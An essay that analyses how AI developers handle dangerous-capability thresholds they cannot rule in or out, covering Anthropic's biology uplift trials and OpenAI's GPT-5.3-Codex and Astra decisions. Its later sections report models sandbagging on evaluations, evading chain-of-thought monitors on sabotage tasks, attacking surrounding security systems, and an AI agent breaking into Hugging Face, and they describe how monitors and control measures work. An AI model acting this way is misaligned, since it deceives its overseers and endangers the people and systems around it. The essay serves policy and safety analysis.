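Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 lacked a dangerous ability to help people acquire biological weapons. In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. With Sonnet 4, the score was 1.70 times as high as with the internet alone. Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the capability out.

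The caution was reasonable with groups this small. Both scores had a margin of 13 points, and pairing the extremes of the two ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3. The trial also had little chance of showing that the capability was present. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, below the fivefold mark.

The other biology results were mixed. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Opus 4 outscored human experts on a virology test with images, but Anthropic considered that test saturated because the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had also outscored them. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process,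 but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

This evidence falls well short of proving that Opus 4 had the capability, but it was enough to justify safeguards with modest drawbacks. The new filters covered a narrow class of information about weapons and, in Anthropic's tests, only moderately increased the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, which reduces the harm from a wrong guess.

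Nine months later, Anthropic was still uncertain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity." Some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for this. The decision rule helps explain why. A company can add a filter on a small probability of danger, while a government that is considering costly rules for a whole industry will want a much higher one. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. (OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra's hacking ability.)

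### What the laboratory trial found

A written plan omits the manual skill that laboratory work requires, so in 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot study with eight people in a real laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), AI gave no visible advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The procedures were basic, and eight people are too few to show much. Anthropic then helped fund a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

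*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

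The five tasks together modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that made cells glow. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

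The AI group did better on more detailed measures. In that group, 68.8 percent completed the cell task, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

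The main result is weak evidence of absence, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had believed beforehand that there was a 30 percent probability that AI doubles the odds and a 70 percent probability that it has no effect. If a trial of an ineffective tool finds no significant benefit 95 percent of the time, this null result should lower the 30 percent only to about 22 percent. If they had instead assigned the 30 percent to a tripling, it should fall to about 11 percent. The actual figures are slightly stronger evidence of absence than this, since fewer people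 finished with AI than without it.

The pooled analysis, which combines the three central tasks, is more informative. It gives a range from 0.69 to 2.35 times. The top of that range is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic regards as acceptable, so if the two measures are comparable, the trial supports ruling out the capability for mid-2025 models. But the participants may not have got the most from the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and it simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

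Results were very different in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies are compatible, because a novice can get the right answer on a screen and still contaminate the cells. But a developer with only the computer-based result might have concluded that the capability was present, and one with only the laboratory result that it was absent.

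The laboratory trial was still useful. METR (2026), in an account by one of the trial's authors, says that it surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also provided a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline will make later trials easier to interpret. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

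### Can a test show that a model lacks a capability?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that failing to find a capability does not show that it is absent. Completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but failing at it sets no upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or further training. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do. A model might also narrowly fail at several component skills but make up the difference with information from a user.

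In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a certain type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. The original result had greatly understated what the model could do. OpenAI accepts the general point, and its framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound.

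The best reply is that a safety decision needs adequate confidence, not proof. In the worked example, the objection concerns the 5 percent of capable models that fail the test. If poor technique raises this share to 20 percent, a fail lowers the probability that M is capable from 30 percent to about 18 percent, instead of to 5 percent. At 40 percent, capable and incapable models fail equally often, so a fail provides no evidence. The objection is serious because the error can be this large, but evaluators can often reduce or estimate it.

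To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators only need to get more out of it than an attacker could, not find everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, but thought that the evaluations of 2024 did not achieve it. Evaluators have an advantage because they can use versions without safety training and can train a model specifically for the dangerous task. This advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights, and it is smaller against a government than against an amateur.

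Work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, suggests how to show that a model lacks a capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that evaluators document how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, train it on relevant examples, and let independent reviewers read the records. It also recommends setting capability thresholds low enough to leave a margin for attackers with better data. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considered the existing techniques flawed but plausibly adequate for the models of that time. Occasionally a developer can rule out a capability without behavioral tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example that knowing how GPT-2 works is enough to conclude that it cannot process audio.

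Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot prove a capability is absent, but they go too far when they say that failing to find it is not, on its own, strong evidence of absence. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5 percent, then 520 clean answers reduce the odds that a model is unsafe about fourteenfold, by Kaur's calculation. At a tenth of those rates, 520 clean answers reduce the odds by less than a quarter. Their objection is therefore much stronger for rare failures, which include many of the catastrophic ones.

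Some later evidence supports Barnett and Thiergart. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so a test with human participants can miss abilities the model has. The safety case template treated sandbagging as less relevant when the concern is human misuse. That view is harder to defend now that Apollo Research has found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes holding back on biology and chemistry questions. If a model fails deliberately whenever it recognizes a test, even a hundred more failures add almost no evidence that it lacks the capability.

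The problem is worst for risks from a model acting on its own, because evaluators must find abilities that the model might use even if no human attacker could bring them out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims undetected. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that its tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they concluded that behavioral tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes release.

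## Treating the threshold as crossed until it is ruled out

OpenAI applied the strict default when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out.

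### Three hacking tests

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced exploits (working methods of attacking a software flaw), carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI tested the first skill with professional-level hacking puzzles, the second with the Cyber Range, and the third with CVE-Bench.

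These tests can rule out High capability because a severe attack requires all three skills. OpenAI described success on all of them as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the puzzles have attack paths scripted in advance and CVE-Bench covers only web applications.

Every earlier model had failed at least one test, and GPT-5.2-Codex had failed on consistency. Its successor passed every test, though it did no better on the puzzles and its CVE-Bench score rose only from 87 to 90 percent. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is about three attempts in 102. Its Cyber Range score rose much more. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the pass mark lay between 87 and 90 percent, and a few lucky attempts could have triggered the safeguards.

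This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because OpenAI only had to accept that it had lost its last good reason for thinking the model harmless, not that a model becomes dangerous at 90 percent.

The company had also anticipated this. *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item from December (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was already assuming new models could pose a High risk and was training them to respond safely to harmful requests. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding. Without this early work, the strict default would have meant holding GPT-5.3-Codex back while engineers built the protections.

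If a model has High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. Fortune (2026) reported a separate dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need extra measures.

### How the default starts and ends

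At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In February, OpenAI treated the threshold as crossed by default because the model had passed hacking tests that would have cleared it if it had failed them. This is milder than treating every untested model as dangerous. Under OpenAI's practice, it is unclear whether the default would have applied if a developer had run no hacking tests.

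The default ends if the developer rules the capability out, and it may then remove the safeguards. It also ends if the developer finds that the model has the capability, because the ordinary duty then applies. Until then, the developer may release the model if the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the same advisory group makes that judgment and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. The group considers how capable the model is, how well the safeguards worked in tests, and what risk other companies' models already pose.

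How well a strict default protects people depends heavily on how much proof the group demands that the safeguards work. If that test is lax, a strict default may protect people little better than a lenient one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the text did not make clear what level of assurance would suffice, even for High capability.

The developer is also judging its own case. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objected to this with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after it did poorly on alignment tests. Jackson approved of the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. The objection seems stronger when a company decides to go ahead, since holding a model back at least costs it money.

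### Astra, August to September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher, to Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

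Over a few days in early August, internal tests of the unreleased model Astra showed large advances in hacking and coding. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. The tests were preliminary, and the company continued testing.

OpenAI acted before the outcome was known. It moved work with Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights. Internal activities that did not meet the new requirements had to stop until they did. Automated monitors began reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working) whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and could call in a security team to interrupt it. OpenAI also planned to have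 government agencies and some outside safety organizations test the model. As far as is known, the government had not demanded any of this. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

On 18 August, many of the paused activities had still not resumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that each had to move to a more secure environment first, and that safety and alignment work had priority. Giving that work priority makes sense under a strict default, because some of it produces the evidence that can end the default.

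On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. This proved little by itself, because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. During this test, it also found two previously unknown flaws in V8 and used them in an attack.

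Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that started when somebody opened a web file. The attack broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

A model without serious hacking ability could hardly have done this, so the result is the kind of evidence that rules a capability in. It is less certain that the result fits the wording of the threshold. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the examples OpenAI described come from browser software and one operating system. The definition also requires that no human intervene, but experts led these assessments. OpenAI reached its conclusion from the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows. A cautious conclusion was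 easier to reach because OpenAI was already treating Astra as it would a Critical model.

OpenAI was able to release the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Safety then depended on those safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also has filters in case it fails to refuse, and at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut, attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

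However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught and sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says that this happened mostly when testers had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules in general. Still, the monitors were one of the safeguards that made the release acceptable. Under the strict default, a developer can act without knowing what its model can do, but it still has to know how well its safeguards work, and part of that had become harder to measure for Astra.

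### The pause after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer because of a security incident, not because of the Astra assessment. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had detected an AI agent that broke into its systems. OpenAI found that the agent ran on several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but not Astra. OpenAI had been testing these models for hacking ability with their refusals reduced.

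The company's statements about the pause do not match perfectly. On 18 August it named both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as background to a general slowdown. On 1 September it wrote more specifically that the two-week pause had followed the incident. Fortune (2026) meanwhile quoted the company as telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." The likeliest account, on all of these statements together, is this:

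| Measure | Prompted by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
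| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both | Restarted on 28 August |
| Stop on work with Astra that did not meet the stricter security requirements | Astra assessment | Work resumed as it met them |
| Monitoring of all use of Astra with tools | Astra assessment | Continued after release |

Before the Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios. Only the last two measures clearly belong to the strict default. They put conditions on work with Astra, and work that met the conditions could continue. Counting the two-week pause as well would greatly overstate how much the default stopped.

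### What the framework required

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI wrote the framework. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

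Fortune read the text as a commitment to pause development of a model once it reached the threshold. If that reading is right and Astra counted as Critical from 7 August, all development of the model should have stopped that day, but some training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new requirements.

OpenAI's own account is more flexible. It told Axios that it would slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and Axios reported this as a requirement of the framework. The framework's text gives some support to this reading. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, which would be strange if development always had to stop. OpenAI could also point out that it had not found Astra to be Critical on 7 August. If the duty to halt began only with the 1 September finding,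 the company believed by then that it had adequate safeguards.

That last defense is weak for a company that applies the strict default. If an unresolved threshold counts as crossed, the duties that come with crossing it should apply too, including the halt. OpenAI's response in August fell between the two readings. It treated Astra as dangerous enough to need the strictest security it had, but not dangerous enough to stop its development altogether.

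Whether OpenAI ever specified a Critical standard is also debatable. The 18 August post describes the new security requirements, and the 1 September post names two dangers the safeguards must cover, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. This may satisfy the wording. But the second post came out two days before the release and mostly describes what OpenAI had already done, so an outsider could not have used it in July to check whether the company was ready.

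OpenAI seems not to have changed the framework before the release. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentioned the framework and still linked to the announcement of the 2025 update. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that the company was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the framework first, so failing to do so did not quite break a promise. But that forecast was the only assurance that somebody would work out the rules for Critical models before one existed.

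GPT-5.3-Codex had been a much easier case. OpenAI had already written down the safeguards for High capability and largely built them, so everyone at the company knew what treating the model as High required. A strict default gives clear direction only when the company knows what it requires, and in August OpenAI had to work that out while it was already supposed to be complying.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

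Anthropic was cautious without treating the threshold as crossed. Its 2025 policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it acknowledged on the update page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic had the same difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5, and when it launched that model, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier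 model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

The result is close to what the strict default would have produced, since a document on the risks of misalignment exists either way. But Anthropic officially holds that the threshold has not been crossed. The promise also replaced a hard question with an easier one. Whether a model could do everything a junior researcher does depends on which tasks one includes and how much supervision one allows. A developer can judge whether one model is clearly more capable than another mostly by comparing their test scores.

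Treating the threshold as crossed works well when the resulting duty is to write a report. A report takes staff time but does not delay customers for long, and it may even improve the evidence, because the writers have to look for ways the model could do harm. The approach would be much less natural if the duty were to halt development. A company that stopped work on a model for months while maintaining that the model was below the threshold would struggle to explain why.

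One drawback is that the threshold officially remains uncrossed, so nothing else that depends on it comes into force. (The ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 raised a similar doubt about the duties attached to the next level.) A sabotage report also need not meet the standard of an affirmative case, in which a company has to argue that it has dealt with the risks. A company that volunteers a report can decide for itself how much the report should prove.

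Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic made the practice general by adopting a new version of its policy, under which it publishes Risk Reports on all its publicly deployed models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, these reports appear every three to six months. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must therefore publish the analysis for later models whether or not anyone can tell if they have crossed the threshold for AI research.

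Some uncertainty remains, because outside review still depends on finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must have an independent party review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The current threshold is much higher than AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes from automation. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold. The higher threshold should make it easier to show that a model is below it, at least for a while. When that becomes hard again, the policy has no rule for whether outside review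 is required.

### Wording on inconclusive results

A company can use the strict default without having promised to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under laws such as California's, says that "out of an abundance of caution" OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The sentence describes past practice, as an example of how OpenAI allows for safety margins. If the next model's results were inconclusive and OpenAI applied no extra safeguards, it would be departing from that practice without breaking a commitment made in this passage.

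The 2025 Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter either. It lets the advisory group request a deep dive when the first tests leave doubt, but gives no instruction for what to do if the deep dive is also inconclusive. The closest it comes to a promise is requiring work on safeguards to start once a model seems likely to cross the threshold, but OpenAI could start that work and still release the model before finishing it.

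Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised the strict default. In the current text, the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, which puts the burden on showing that the capability is present. The threshold for misaligned models instead covers systems with wide access and some capacity for independent action if it is *plausible* that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. A developer that cannot rule out such sabotage will usually have to admit that it is plausible, so this threshold hardly needs a default rule. Anthropic notes that the safety argument can be fairly simple while the risk is only plausible, but must draw on more kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

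That seems a better design than a high threshold treated as crossed by default, because nobody has to pretend that a model has an ability it may not have. But "plausible" needs some limit, because with enough imagination almost any capable model could be called a plausible saboteur.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, relied on early-warning tests. If a model reached a test's alert threshold, the company would assess how close the model was to the dangerous level and prepare a response. The framework did not specify what would follow if that assessment was inconclusive. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 came closer to requiring evidence that the threshold had been crossed. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company could not reduce the risk. That wording is hard to apply to a model that only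 might enable such an attack.

Companies therefore apply the strict default more often than they bind themselves to it. This matters most when caution would set a company back. OpenAI's record with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra is good evidence of how it behaves when safeguards are ready or nearly ready, but weaker evidence of how it would behave if they took a year to build and a competitor were about to release a similar model.

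### Cost, signal and deadline

The strict default does burden harmless models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models like M, 420 of the 705 that pass the test lack the dangerous capability, so about 60% of the safeguards go to models that do not need them. The safeguards are still worthwhile if each costs 1 and averts a harm of 50 when the model has the capability. Safeguarding all 705 models then costs 705 and averts a harm of 14,250 from the 285 that have it.

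A halt that costs 20 is barely worth its cost even for the models that pass. If the developers also halt the models that fail, because a 5 percent chance of danger is too high to count as ruled out, the halts cost 20,000 in total and avert 15,000 in harm. So the objection is weak against filters but strong against halts, unless the possible harm is far greater than in the example. The harm from Critical capabilities may well be that great. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

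A developer can also reduce the burden by choosing measures between a filter and a full halt, as OpenAI did with Astra. Even so, OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and the security work caused long delays to research. The company also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking and the work of defenders who would fix security flaws.

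Outsiders may also learn little from the label. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex and its other recent models as High in biology, so nobody can tell from the label alone which of them would help an attacker most. Anthropic found in biology that governments have little reason to act when a company can say only that it has not ruled something out.

The developer can answer this by publishing the evidence along with the label. For example, the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes three tests and their weaknesses, and states explicitly that passing them is not proof. Readers learn more from this than from being told only that the threshold was or was not crossed. The first warning about Astra was vague, but it gave other companies and security teams almost four weeks' notice that a much stronger hacking model would be released.

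It is harder to defend the lack of a deadline. Once the safeguards are in place and the model is on sale, nothing in the strict default obliges the developer to find out whether it was right. On 1 September, almost seven months after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI still referred to it as the first model it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity. For a model that newer ones have overtaken, this may not matter much. But if the capability was absent, users have put up with unnecessary restrictions, and if it was present, OpenAI has missed a chance to learn how well its three tests predict it. (What this does to a company's willingness to pay for better tests is a larger subject.)

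With Astra, the answer came within a month, probably because paused research and a delayed product gave OpenAI strong reasons to keep testing. It did not have those reasons after it had released GPT-5.3-Codex. A framework could create some of the same pressure by setting a deadline for the developer to either reach a finding or publish what it has tried and what is still missing.

OpenAI already uses a deadline of this kind on a much smaller scale. When its monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A question about biological weapons would take much longer to settle. Six months might be reasonable for a study of novices in a laboratory, and a few weeks for a hacking test, with an extension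 if the developer can show why it needs one.

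## Deciding by substitute tests and expert judgement

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it applied the strict default to the model's hacking ability but not to its long-range autonomy. It had no adequate test for autonomy, so it relied on proxy evaluations and its own experts' opinion, and concluded that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required.

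### When a proxy can support a decision

A proxy evaluation, such as the questions M's developer asked about laboratory work, can substitute for a missing test only if its score rises and falls with the real ability. The developer can check this by putting several models through both the proxy and a more direct study and comparing the results. In OpenAI's tracked categories, quick automated tests serve as proxies, and one purpose of the deep dives is to validate them. A proxy may not track the real ability even when the two seem obviously linked. In the biology studies described earlier, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but did not significantly increase the number who finished the laboratory work.

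The developer must also choose both the test and the cut-off before it sees the results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex and several earlier models two sets of questions about laboratory work that had gone wrong. On 108 questions about common published procedures, every model scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On 350 virology questions, every model scored above 22.1 percent, the median expert's score. A developer that chose between these tests afterward could report either that its models were worse than experts or that they were better.

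Finally, the developer has to know whether the proxy is easier or harder than the dangerous task, because otherwise a low score is no more reassuring than a high one. If the proxy is easier, some harmless models will pass it, but few dangerous models will fail. If it is harder, a dangerous model may fail it and be cleared. OpenAI's three hacking tests are easier than the real task, so they could clear a model but not show that it was dangerous.

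Expert judgment can make up for some weaknesses in a proxy, because an expert may notice that it leaves out something important. But outsiders can only weigh that judgment if they know what the experts looked at and what would have changed their minds. At OpenAI, the company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The group may ask for independent opinions but does not have to. Its agreement with the company's conclusion should therefore reassure outsiders only a little.

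### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute was over safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI's framework requires for large-scale internal use of a model with High capability in cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, and the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which sets out how well the company's safeguards reduce a risk. However, OpenAI thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency toward misalignment.

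OpenAI's main defense was that the duty did not apply. In a note in the system card, the company wrote that it had recently realized the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs together with long-range autonomy. In the same passage, it admitted that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies instead. It named one, TerminalBench, a public test of how well models complete command-line tasks.

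The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were clear and that OpenAI was calling them ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

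OpenAI replied that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. It said that proxy evaluations had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The two sides disagreed about whether the framework made autonomy a condition, whether the proxies showed that the model lacked it, and whether a company may clarify its rules when it releases a model. OpenAI could be right about the framework's wording and still have had too little evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

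### Was autonomy a condition?

A table in the framework has separate columns for the risk associated with each capability threshold and the safeguards required. In the row for High hacking ability, the risk column lists the danger that this ability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could let a model get around sandboxing or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

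In OpenAI's favor, the safeguards are supposed to address the risk listed beside them, and the column heading calls them "risk-specific." If the danger arises only when a model is autonomous, there is little reason to require the safeguard for other models. But readers will look to the requirements to learn what OpenAI must do, and the only further condition there is the scale of internal use. OpenAI probably met that condition, since its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as "instrumental in creating itself."

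A second table covers the Research Categories, including long-range autonomy, for which the potential response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. This fits the critics' reading somewhat better. If hacking ability alone already triggers the safeguards, the second table extends the duty to autonomous models with High capability in biology or AI self-improvement, whereas on OpenAI's reading it mostly repeats what the first table says about hacking. However, OpenAI called these responses only "potential," so they are weak evidence for either reading.

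The framework also lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, with long-range autonomy evaluations as the suggested evidence. Under this passage, a lack of autonomy seems to be one way to fulfill the duty rather than a reason the duty never arises. The difference affects the burden of proof. To fulfill the duty this way, OpenAI would have to show that the ability is absent, using the kind of evaluation it said it did not have, whereas if autonomy is a condition of the duty, OpenAI can say that it has seen no sign of it.

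*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, on the blog thezvi, agrees with Calvin that the text was unambiguous, and reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the company's explanations unconvincing. Calling the text unambiguous goes a little too far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted the ambiguity in 2025, before anything depended on how the text was read. Its main text said that High hacking ability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards, and a footnote added that long-range autonomy might be needed as well. That still seems right, because the critics' reading fits the text better but OpenAI's is possible.

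### Did the proxies rule autonomy out?

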